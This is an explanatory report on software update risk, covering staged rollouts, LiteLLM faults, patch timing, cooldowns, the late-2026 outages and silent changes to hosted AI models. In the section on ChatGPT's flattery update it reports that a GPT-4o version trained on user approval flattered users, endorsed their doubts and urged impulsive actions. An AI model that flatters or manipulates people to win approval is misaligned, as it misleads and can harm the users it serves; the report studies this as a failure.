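If the conditions that trigger a defect come together at random on one day in 100, a four-week rollout will miss them 75% of the time (0.99^28). Microsoft would have had to wait about ten weeks for an even chance of seeing them, and almost ten months for a 95% chance, while users went without the fix.

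Waiting also works less well against failures that spread. If only 5% of servers have the defect and one of them stops, most of its traffic moves to servers without the defect, which can handle the load. The failure therefore doesn't cascade, and it looks like an ordinary hardware fault. The danger appears only once most servers have the update, when the rollout is nearly over.

Microsoft would have been more likely to find its defect if it had load-tested the newest servers with realistic traffic and some of the servers switched off. No set of tests covers every combination, so it also makes sense to limit how far an undiscovered defect can spread. Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) lists Microsoft's plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide the gateway's capacity into partitions and change how Teams traffic reacts to a failure. These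 measures should help against unforeseen faults if the new barriers work better than the old ones.

A staged rollout also depends on the software that carries it out. In September 2020, Microsoft meant to release an update for Azure AD, its sign-in service, only to an internal test group. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft posts root cause analysis* (2020) reproduces the company's explanation that a latent defect in the rollout system sent the update straight to the live service. The same defect damaged the records needed for an automatic rollback, so staff had to reverse the update by hand. During the resulting outage, only 17% of sign-in attempts in the Americas succeeded.

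### Faults in LiteLLM without an attacker

Two attacks in 2026 produced three malicious versions of LiteLLM, and the project's developers also reported at least eleven incidents that year that involved no attacker. Most of these incidents affected only users with a particular set-up, and several lasted only a few hours. An operator is therefore more likely to face an ordinary fault than an attack, though an attack that steals keys can do much more harm.

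The July incident is an example of a fault that ordinary monitoring misses. It affected companies that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, through LiteLLM and Amazon's Bedrock service. Such an assistant repeatedly sends the model a long, mostly unchanged conversation. To save work, the provider can cache the processed beginning of the conversation and charge less for the parts it reuses. But a change near the start makes everything cached after it unusable.

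Versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 of LiteLLM moved some instructions from the middle of the conversation to the top. LiteLLM reports that the share of successful cache lookups fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45% for the customers who noticed, and that their teams' daily spending rose two- to threefold. The model still gave correct answers and every request appeared to succeed, so customers could see the fault only in their cache statistics and bills. The developers fixed it on 10 July, six days after it began.

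The increase is about as large as one would expect. If text from the cache costs a tenth of the normal price, the input costs 19% of the full price when 90% of it comes from the cache, 59.5% when 45% does, and 77.5% when 25% does. A drop from 90% to 45% or 25% therefore makes the input roughly three to four times as expensive. The total bill rises by a smaller proportion because the price of the model's answers doesn't change.

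A staged rollout monitored only for errors would have revealed no problem with these versions, and everyone would have received them. The retailer could have caught the fault by comparing the cost of a fixed set of requests before and after the update. Its existing test of answer quality would have shown no difference.

LiteLLM's developers accept the blame but also point to a poorly documented change in how new Claude models and Claude Code use system messages. The gateway has to keep up with many providers, and a change made for one can break requests to another. In February, a fix for OpenAI's software made vLLM reject every request for embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to compare texts by meaning. Users who ran LiteLLM with vLLM, as the retailer does, could not get embeddings for about three hours.

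Many of the other faults needed a particular condition before they showed:

| When in 2026 | What went wrong | When it showed |
|---|---|---|
| February | The gateway closed connections that it was still using | By default after ten minutes, or once the cache was full |
| March | Logs recorded secret keys in plain text | With custom safeguards that returned the whole request |
| April | The gateway froze for 30 to 120 seconds, and the system that supervised it shut it down | When the database became unreachable |
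| September | Records of failed requests filled the computer's memory | When a model provider and a supporting data store failed together |

A five-minute test would have missed the February fault. The March fault let anyone with permission to read the logs see some of the same kinds of secrets that the attackers stole that month.

The September fault began with a one-line code change meant to hide credentials in the gateway's records of failed attempts. Because of the way the program copied these records, they roughly doubled in size with every retry. At that rate, a one-kilobyte record would exceed 27 gigabytes after 25 retries, and LiteLLM found a single request for that much memory. One large customer had repeated crashes over three days.

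Three days before the developers declared the version stable, someone had reported a growth problem in the same part of the program. The developers had merged a fix two days before the release, but only into the following version. They added it to the stable version on 9 September, after the crashes.

In both April and September, the gateway failed because something else had already failed, but the earlier calculation about the retailer's two hosted models assumed that the gateway and the models fail independently. The retailer needs the gateway most when its first provider is down and requests have to go to the second. If the gateway crashed during half of those outages, the second provider would help in only the other half, however reliable it was.

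## How soon should an update be installed?

In March 2026, companies that were slow to update the LiteLLM gateway were safer than those that updated at once, because the newest versions stole their keys. In April, delaying updates put companies at risk, because the gateway had a flaw that let outsiders read and change its database, including the stored keys, without logging in. According to SC Media, attackers were exploiting the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure.

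A rule against installing any release less than three days old would have kept out March's malicious packages, which PyPI removed within hours. But in April it would have delayed the fix until after the attacks had begun.

### Weighing a known hole against an unknown fault

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) argued that administrators could calculate when to install a patch, an update that closes a security hole. Once a patch is released, the hole is public, and the chance of a break-in rises as attackers share tools for exploiting it. Meanwhile, the chance of unknowingly installing a bad patch falls, because other people install it first and report what breaks. Beattie and colleagues advised waiting until the risk of a bad patch falls to the level of the risk of a break-in, with each risk weighted by the cost of recovering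 from it.

A simple model shows how the best delay depends on each of these things. If an operator waits d days before installing an update, the expected cost is

hLd + rB·exp(−d/τ)

The first part is the expected loss from leaving the hole open, where h is the chance of an attack each day and L is the loss from one. The second part is the expected loss from installing a bad update, where r is the chance that the update is bad and B is the loss from installing a bad one. The last input, τ, describes how fast people discover bad updates. After τ days, 37% of them are still undiscovered, and after 2τ days, 14% are.

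Waiting another day is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk than it adds. That stops being true after τ·ln(rB/(τhL)) days, so this is the best delay. If the formula gives a negative number, the operator should install the update immediately.

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of updates are bad, a successful attack does five times as much harm as a bad update (B = 1 and L = 5), and τ is three days. The best delay is then about three days if the chance of attack is 0.05% per day, and zero if it is 0.5%.

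| Delay | Cost per 1,000 updates, h = 0.005% | Cost per 1,000 updates, h = 0.05% | Cost per 1,000 updates, h = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 days | 8.1 | 14.9 | 82 |
| 7 days | 3.7 | 19.4 | 177 |
| 14 days | 3.7 | 35.2 | 350 |
| Best delay | About 10 days | About 3 days | None |

Waiting too long is a much worse mistake than installing too soon. Waiting three days cuts the cost by about a quarter in the middle column but quadruples it in the last. An operator who thinks the two columns are equally likely should install at once, because the cost rises in proportion to h and the average of the two values of h, 0.275%, is above the 0.13% at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

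In the middle column, the model's optimal delay is also never much longer than three days, whatever the value of τ. A short wait is enough if people find bad updates within hours, and if they take weeks, each extra day of waiting is too unlikely to expose a bad update to justify leaving the security hole open.

Beattie and colleagues used a slightly different rule. They wrote that the total risk is lowest where the two risks are equal, which isn't generally true. At h = 0.05%, the two rules happen to agree to within an hour. At 0.5%, under theirs the operator would wait more than 15 hours, and the expected cost would be 61% higher than if the update were installed immediately.

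### How often are patches bad?

To quantify their rule, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public list of vulnerabilities. Makers had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Half of the 20 problems were found within 17.5 days, though one took 500 days. The rate of discovery slowed after ten days and again after 30, so they suggested patching at one of those points. In 2004, Shostack, a co-author, summarized the result as about one patch in six being replaced, mostly within about 30 days.

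With r at 18% and τ at 25 days, which matches their median, the model gives a best delay of 26 days at h = 0.05%, close to the longer of their two suggestions. At h = 0.5%, the best delay is still zero.

These figures are old, and some of the revised patches may have had only minor faults. The model's curve is also a rough fit, since it implies an average of 25 days to discovery and the actual average was 64. A few defects, like the one in Microsoft 365's gateways, stay hidden for months, and no reasonable delay would avoid them.

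Beattie and colleagues found no good data on the chance of a break-in, which depends heavily on the site, and left administrators to estimate it. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later applied methods from economics to the timing of patches in large organisations. They too wrote that practical use would need more detail, such as how much each business process depends on a given system. The uncertainty about h matters more than the choice of model, because a tenfold change in h can turn a delay of days into no delay.

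### Staged rollouts and cooldowns

In a staged rollout, the maker usually decides who waits. For example, 1% of systems might get an update on the first day, another 9% on the second and the rest on the third. Systems then wait 1.9 days on average, so a staged rollout of a security fix leaves holes open, as any other delay does. An operator with many machines can also stage an update across them.

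A cooldown is a rule that an operator sets in its own installer. The installer skips any release younger than a set age and installs the newest one that is old enough. Unlike a pinned dependency, a package with a cooldown still updates automatically, so nobody has to remember to change the version.

A one-day cooldown would have blocked the 2026 package attacks on axios, TanStack and LiteLLM, because someone noticed each malicious version within about three hours of its release. The delay would have done little harm for most packages, because many updates don't close a security hole. For those updates, h is zero, and the operator loses only a day's use of whatever is new.

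Security fixes need an exception to the cooldown, as the April flaw in LiteLLM shows. But an attacker could exploit that exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. LiteLLM had a similar problem with its own release process, which it relaxed for urgent fixes days before the October attack. An exception is probably safer if it requires a warning from someone other than the publisher, such as an entry in a public vulnerability database, and if a person reads the warning before waiving the cooldown.

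An operator can sometimes make a vulnerability less dangerous before installing the update. In April, LiteLLM's maintainers told anyone who couldn't upgrade to change one setting, which removed the path to the vulnerable part of the program. Such a change lowers h in the model, which lengthens the best delay.

### What if everyone waits?

The usual objection to cooldowns is that they work only if somebody else installs first. If everyone waits three days to install a release, nobody learns anything from running it in that time. Beattie and colleagues raised this objection to their own advice in a footnote, and added that they did not expect everyone to follow it.

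LiteLLM's March attack gives a rough idea of when this would start to matter. PyPI received its first malware report after 79 minutes. At the average rate, there had been about 62,000 downloads of the two malicious versions by then. Suppose every download had the same small chance of leading to a report:

| Share of users with a one-day cooldown | Expected time to the first report | Would the cooldown have protected them? |
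|---|---|---|
| None | 79 minutes | Nobody had one |
| 90% | 13 hours | Probably |
| 99% | 5.5 days | Probably not |

So most users of a very popular package could wait to install an update, and those who installed it early would still provide the warning. For a package with a few hundred downloads a day, a much smaller share of users could wait. The estimate is based on a single attack that was unusually easy to notice because a bug in the malware exposed it, and a less conspicuous theft would take longer to find.

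Scanners weaken the objection because they examine a release whether or not anyone installs it. Socket's scanner flagged each of the malicious TanStack versions within six minutes. Even if everyone had waited a day to install updates, the cooldown would have worked there, as long as the registry or the users' own tools had acted on the warning. But operators would then all depend on the same few scanning companies, and an attack that those companies missed would get past everyone's cooldown at about the same time. Attackers can also write malware that does nothing for a week, which would defeat people who watch what a program does, though a scanner could still find the code in the file.

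The objection is much stronger for ordinary faults. A malware scanner would not have flagged the LiteLLM versions that raised customers' bills in July, because the code wasn't malicious. Someone had to run those versions and look at the bill to find the fault. If every customer had used the same three-day cooldown, just as many would have encountered the fault, three days later.

Cooldowns of different lengths avoid this. If some operators wait one day, others three and others seven, the effect is similar to a staged rollout, but needs no coordination. Beattie and colleagues also pointed out that organisations with good testing help everyone else when they report the bugs they find. The retailer could do the same by installing new versions immediately on a test machine that holds no real keys, reporting any bugs, and updating its live gateway later.

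### OpenAI's two delays

OpenAI was still introducing cooldowns when the TanStack attack happened. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published two days later, reports that the malware reached two employees' devices.

The malware got into some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could access and stole a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers reached customer data or production systems, or altered its software. It isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended user sessions, replaced the credentials in those repositories and temporarily restricted releases of new code. It also hired an outside firm to help investigate.

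After the axios attack in March, OpenAI had sped up work on several security measures, including better protection for the credentials in its build pipeline, software to check where new packages came from, and a cooldown (the package-manager setting minimumReleaseAge). It was introducing these in phases, and the two devices did not yet have the new settings. OpenAI says those settings would have prevented the download. For the cooldown, this is very plausible, because people found the malicious packages quickly. Checking provenance alone would not have helped, because the packages had valid provenance records.

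A staged rollout had therefore delayed the protection against bad updates. Axios was attacked in March and TanStack on 11 May, so OpenAI had at least 41 days between the two attacks. Phasing in a new setting is normally sensible, since a cooldown can stop developers from getting a package they need. But an employee can undo such a setting in a minute, so a bad one does little harm (B in the model). The possible loss from a stolen credential was large, and OpenAI knew that attackers were active, so a faster rollout would have been better.

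The second delay was OpenAI's deliberate choice to wait until 12 June, 30 days after the announcement, to revoke its old macOS certificate. The affected repositories contained certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its apps so that computers and phones can recognise them as genuine. Someone with a stolen certificate might be able to sign a fake ChatGPT app, so OpenAI began re-signing its apps with new certificates.

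Revoking the old certificate at once could have caused macOS to block new downloads and first launches of apps signed with it. Waiting gave Mac users time to update through the apps themselves. In the meantime, OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate. Notarization is a check by Apple that macOS normally requires before it will open a program. A fake app would not be notarized, so macOS would refuse to run it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI also reviewed all past notarizations, found no unexpected ones, and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse.

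The month's delay is easier to defend than the 41 days because OpenAI had first reduced the chance of an attack, and immediate revocation would have inconvenienced people. Some risk remained for users who ignore warnings. OpenAI also warned that after 12 June the old versions would get no more updates and might stop working.

### The surge of patches in 2026

Operators now have to decide much more often how soon to install an update. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to a count by the security company Qualys cited in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). AI tools that search code for flaws account for much of the growth. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says these tools let companies find ten times as many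 vulnerabilities.

A larger batch of fixes is also more likely to contain a bad one. If each fix had a 0.1% chance of breaking something, a batch of 60 would have a 6% chance of containing at least one bad fix, and a batch of 1,200 would have a 70% chance. No company runs every product that Microsoft patches, so the increase for any one operator would be smaller.

Attackers exploit only a small share of vulnerabilities. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. So h is very low for a typical vulnerability, but attackers can exploit the few they choose extremely quickly.

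WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, had such a flaw in July, which let an attacker take control of a standard site without a password. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) reports that the security company Searchlight Cyber found it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. WordPress released its patches on 17 July. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) shows that Wordfence released a firewall rule against the attack the same day, so some sites had protection before they installed the patch. Searchlight Cyber says attackers were exploiting the flaw less than two days after the patches came out.

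In October, attackers tried to exploit two flaws in PHP, the programming language that WordPress and many other sites use, before a fix was released. The developers planned to publish the fix for the flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, on 21 October and asked those who knew about it to keep quiet until then. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October. A few hours before the planned release, the security company Chainguard allegedly published software images that already contained the fixes, which would have shown a careful reader where the flaws were.

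The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a summary of reports by WIRED, The Guardian and others, says researchers identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. In August 2026, researchers at the company Calif built working exploits, partly with AI. Flaws that had seemed harmless became urgent to fix, so an operator can't safely estimate h only once.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw within 45 minutes of its disclosure, and later millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed updates. Beattie and colleagues had left taking services offline out of their model because they reasoned that anyone who can do without a service probably shouldn't be running it.

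For several days the attacks seemed to have failed. One likely reason is that modern systems randomly rearrange programs in memory, as the Air Force workshop had recommended in 2007. The delay gave operators a little more time to install the fix. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. By then PHP's developers had also announced a related flaw in fully patched versions, so operators who had rushed to install the first fix would soon need another.

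Security companies disagree about what has changed. Michael Clark of Sysdig, quoted by SC Media, says attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 and now take hours. Hanah-Marie Darley of Geordie AI replies that fast exploitation is nothing new, and that attackers have become more precise. In the April attack on LiteLLM, they targeted the keys directly instead of scanning widely. Both could be right, since an average of 23 days can include many fast attacks. The fastest attacks matter more to an operator than the average, and 10 or 30 days is now far too long to leave a serious vulnerability unpatched on a machine exposed to the internet.

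### Did hurried patching cause November's outages?

Six large American organisations had serious outages between 12 and 17 November 2026, and several officials blamed the rush to patch. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption. Republic World's *NSA Internal Network Goes Offline Amid Week Of US System Outages* quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying that AI was creating enormous pressure to patch vulnerabilities "immediately, often all at once", though he added that investigators still had to establish the causes. The Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that many organisations were upgrading around the same time.

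*Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that Rubio also called the events distinct, with different causes. Clayton told Congress there was no sign that they were related. These statements are compatible with the first ones, because the same pressure to make changes quickly could lead to several unrelated faults. But showing that it did would require evidence from each outage, and the operators' own accounts provide little.

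| Outage | What the operator or its contractor has said | Evidence of hurried security patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A defect in a fix from July | None: the rollout took weeks and the fix then ran for months |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Incompatible network equipment, after work on a telephone circuit | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | None, though an official blamed a new release |
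| United Airlines, 16 November | A system outage, since resolved | None |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Routine maintenance | A senior official blamed PHP patches |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | None: Apple gave no details |

The FAA outage stopped flights across the country for about four hours. It began while a contractor, L3Harris, was replacing copper wire with optical fibre, and the FAA's head saw no evidence of AI-related problems (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). L3Harris later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which the change of cable had made worse. Messages flooded the network and disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centres that control flights between airports (KSL, *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor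 says*).

The FAA had not confirmed that explanation when L3Harris gave it, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the equipment, disputes it. Its chief executive, quoted in AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, says the device wasn't a router and worked as L3Harris had configured it, with an unnecessary feature switched on. The dispute is about a hardware upgrade, and neither company has mentioned a security patch.

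JPMorgan Chase told customers that its problem was a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems", according to IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages*. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports that an FBI official told Fox Business the bug came from a release the bank had installed that morning. If so, an update caused the outage, but nobody has said that it was a security update or that the bank rushed it. The bank called the incident isolated, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*.

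The best evidence for the officials' claim concerns the NSA, whose network for classified messages had problems for three days. The NSA's own statement mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance". *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that, according to Clayton, some systems had not come back up as expected after patches for PHP. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who gave the same cause. Neuberger also guessed that multiple patches were to blame, according to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*.

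Even if the PHP patches were responsible, it isn't clear that the agency hurried. The NSA (2026) had recommended critical PHP patches to others in October, and the first fixes came out 27 days before its network failed. It may have been installing a later fix, or spent those weeks testing. The patch may not have been faulty either, since restarting an old system can reveal an existing problem.

The outages are much better evidence for the broader claim that changing a working system is risky. Five of the six followed a deliberate change, and the cause of the sixth is unknown. That is a reason to test updates and to make sure they can be undone. The outages are weak evidence for installing security fixes more slowly, because only one has any known connection to such a fix, and the outage reports leave out the break-ins that fast patching prevented.

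Hurried patching would raise r, because makers would have less time to test, and faster attackers would raise h. If both rose tenfold, the best delay in the model would stay the same, but the expected cost would be ten times higher. Since changing the delay wouldn't reduce that cost, operators would have to lower one of the inputs, for example with better tests, a quicker rollback or a firewall rule that protects the system while they wait.

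### Who may delay an update?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act mainly regulates makers of hardware and software, and most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, issue security updates separately from feature updates. This would make it much easier for an operator to install security updates quickly and put a cooldown on feature updates.

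The act also requires suitable products to install security updates automatically by default. Users must be able to turn automatic updates off easily and to postpone an update temporarily. The requirement isn't meant for components of other products, or for products whose users wouldn't expect automatic updates, including many in professional networks. The retailer could therefore keep its cooldown.

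A maker has less freedom, although the act sets no deadline for completing a staged rollout. Taking a few days to deliver a fix safely is probably defensible, but taking several weeks would be hard to justify for a vulnerability that attackers were already exploiting. Since 11 September 2026, makers have also had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product.

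The United States leaves more of the decision to the operator. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies have to follow and many companies adopt voluntarily. Under its control on fixing flaws, an organisation tests updates for side effects before installing them, and installs security updates within a period it sets. In August 2025, after an executive order called for guidance on deploying patches securely and reliably, NIST added controls on finding the root cause of a fault, designing systems to withstand failures and recording events in a consistent format.

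None of these additions sets a number of days, but separate directives set deadlines for civilian agencies. A 2019 directive gives them 15 days to fix critical vulnerabilities and 30 days to fix high-severity ones on internet-accessible systems. A 2021 directive adds a government list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, which agencies must fix by the dates it lists.

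## What happens when a provider changes a hosted model or its safeguards?

A cooldown delays only updates that the operator's own machine fetches, so it can't delay changes a provider makes to a hosted model.

### What can change behind one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by where they happen. A provider can change the model itself, by training it further or by quantizing it (storing its weights as less precise numbers to save memory). It can also change the system around the model, including the system prompt, the safety classifiers, the routing of requests and how much computing the model may use for an answer. The provider's chatbot can also differ from the service it sells to developers. A silent update is an undisclosed change that noticeably affects users.

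*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model behind a name but delivers it differently, for example with new filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider puts another model behind the name or removes the old one. DeepSeek's floating name "deepseek-chat" is a clear case of product drift, since the model behind it changed over ten documented releases in nineteen months.

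One name can refer to two models at the same time. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, kept the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two by month.

Outsiders can detect some undisclosed changes by watching log probabilities, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. These scores should stay fairly steady unless something in the model or the server changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested a single token every hour from 189 endpoints (each a model at a particular provider's address) for more than four months. It compared each set of 24 samples with the previous set and flagged a difference only if it was large in absolute terms and unusually large for that endpoint. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total,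 at seven of the ten providers.

The researchers couldn't check these results against the providers' records. The hosting companies Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The scores can also shift without the answers changing enough for a customer to notice.

### What a snapshot freezes

A model snapshot is a dated version of a hosted model that the provider promises not to change. It freezes the weights, which prevents product drift until the provider retires the snapshot, but not version drift in the classifiers, the router or the code that picks each token. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the most likely token every time. This reduces random variation in the answers but doesn't stop the rest of the system from changing.

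The same snapshot can also behave differently when different companies host it. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Together AI and Groq both run gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but only Together AI states the precision it uses.

Customers mostly have to take the provider's word for what they are getting. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model developers on what they disclose:

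| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model names | 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 |
| Documentation of names that customers can pin | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each floating name currently points to | 2 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| A way to confirm that the model in use is the one in the safety report | 0 |

Six of the nine also restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either directly or through broader rules against competitors, which discourages outsiders from checking for themselves. One person did the scoring and a second reviewed the evidence. The scores are based on public documents, so they measure disclosure and don't show how often providers make changes.

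Abraham and Bucknall argue that better verification is technically possible, because the hosting company Replicate already identifies each model version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. This is an improvement, but customers still rely on Replicate to run the files that the hash describes.

Snapshots don't last indefinitely. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but may retire preview models after only about two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns shows how long a customer can stay on one snapshot:

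| Snapshot | Date in its name | Notice given | Shutdown | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months |

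Customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three months' notice. Neither model looks like a specialised variant, and OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter period. Snapshots also seem to be retired sooner than they used to be, but the list isn't enough to show this, because it includes only models with a shutdown date. A recent model can appear on it only if its life is short.

A customer can sometimes keep a model for longer by buying access through another provider. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere's Command R from March 2024 lasted about eleven months longer on Bedrock than on Cohere's own service.

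### How a better model can give worse answers

When a snapshot shuts down, the retailer has to accept new weights. The new model will usually score higher on average, but it may get some questions wrong that the old model got right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls these new errors negative flips and the opposite changes, from wrong to right, positive flips.

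Suppose the old model answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly and the new one answers 85. The new model's 15 mistakes could all be on questions that the old model got right, which would make 15 answers newly wrong and 20 newly right. If the two models' mistakes were independent, the new model would get 15% of the old model's 80 right answers wrong, which is 12. The score rises by five points in both cases, as it would if the new model still answered all 80 of those questions correctly.

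The negative flip rate measures how often the new model gets a case wrong that the old model got right. It can be given as a share of all cases (up to 15% here) or as a share of the cases the old model got right (up to 18.75%), so anyone comparing two published rates needs to check which definition each source uses.

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to changes in hosted models by comparing versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now far out of date. Sheng and Lu studied newer open-weight models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026). They counted negative flips, which are questions that the old model answered correctly and the new model got wrong. They gave both models in each pair the same questions and made them always choose the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the differences. They reported negative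 flips as a share of the old model's correct answers.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Right before | Newly wrong | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | −0.6 | 951 | 277 | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K, school mathematics | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 | 2.6% |
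| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MATH, harder mathematics | +23.6 | 1,139 | 228 | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MBPP, short programs | +2.8 | 296 | 40 | 13.5% |

In the first row, Qwen3 answered only about 63 more of the 3,000 questions correctly, but about 428 answers became right and 365 became wrong. In the fourth row, the new Llama was much better at mathematics but failed a fifth of the problems the old one could solve.

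The multiple-choice figures probably exaggerate the problem. The models had to answer without working anything out first and got fewer than half the questions right, so some of the old model's correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Sheng and Lu found that negative flips on these tests were concentrated among questions where the old model had little confidence. The pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming, where the new model more often failed on questions that the old model had answered correctly and had seemed confident about.

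These models all have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Sheng and Lu switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The largest hosted models make fewer mistakes on such tests, which leaves less room for negative flips, but few comparable counts exist for them. Customers can count the flips themselves while both snapshots are available. The retailer could ask each one the same few hundred questions and read every answer that has become wrong, since one new mistake about refunds may matter more to it than ten about a brand's history.

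Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three cases they present, by 1.8 percentage points. The benefit was limited because the old model gets some questions wrong that the new one gets right. With a hosted model, the method stops working when the provider shuts down the old snapshot.

### ChatGPT's flattery update

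On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a sycophantic one. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One was a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training on their approval probably made the sycophancy worse.

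Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well, a decision it has since called wrong.

The trial with users could hardly have been an independent check, because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, the same signal it had just added to the training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well in it. This is a common-cause failure, since the training and the test shared a flaw.

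By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough complaints and internal signals to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. Users didn't have to do anything to get the fix, but they had been given little warning of the original update, because OpenAI had expected it to be subtle and had not announced it prominently.

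### Claude's answers got worse with the same weights

Anyone who stayed on an old snapshot would have avoided a problem like ChatGPT's. Snapshots didn't prevent Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025, which came from the hardware and software that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the three overlapping bugs responsible.

The first bug began on 5 August and initially sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load sent many more requests to these servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

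About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. This is much higher than the share of requests that were misrouted, because each person sends many requests. Even at a steady misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual requests weren't independent, because once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had much worse service than the averages suggest.

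The second bug was a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. Anthropic introduced it on 25 August and reversed it on 2 September.

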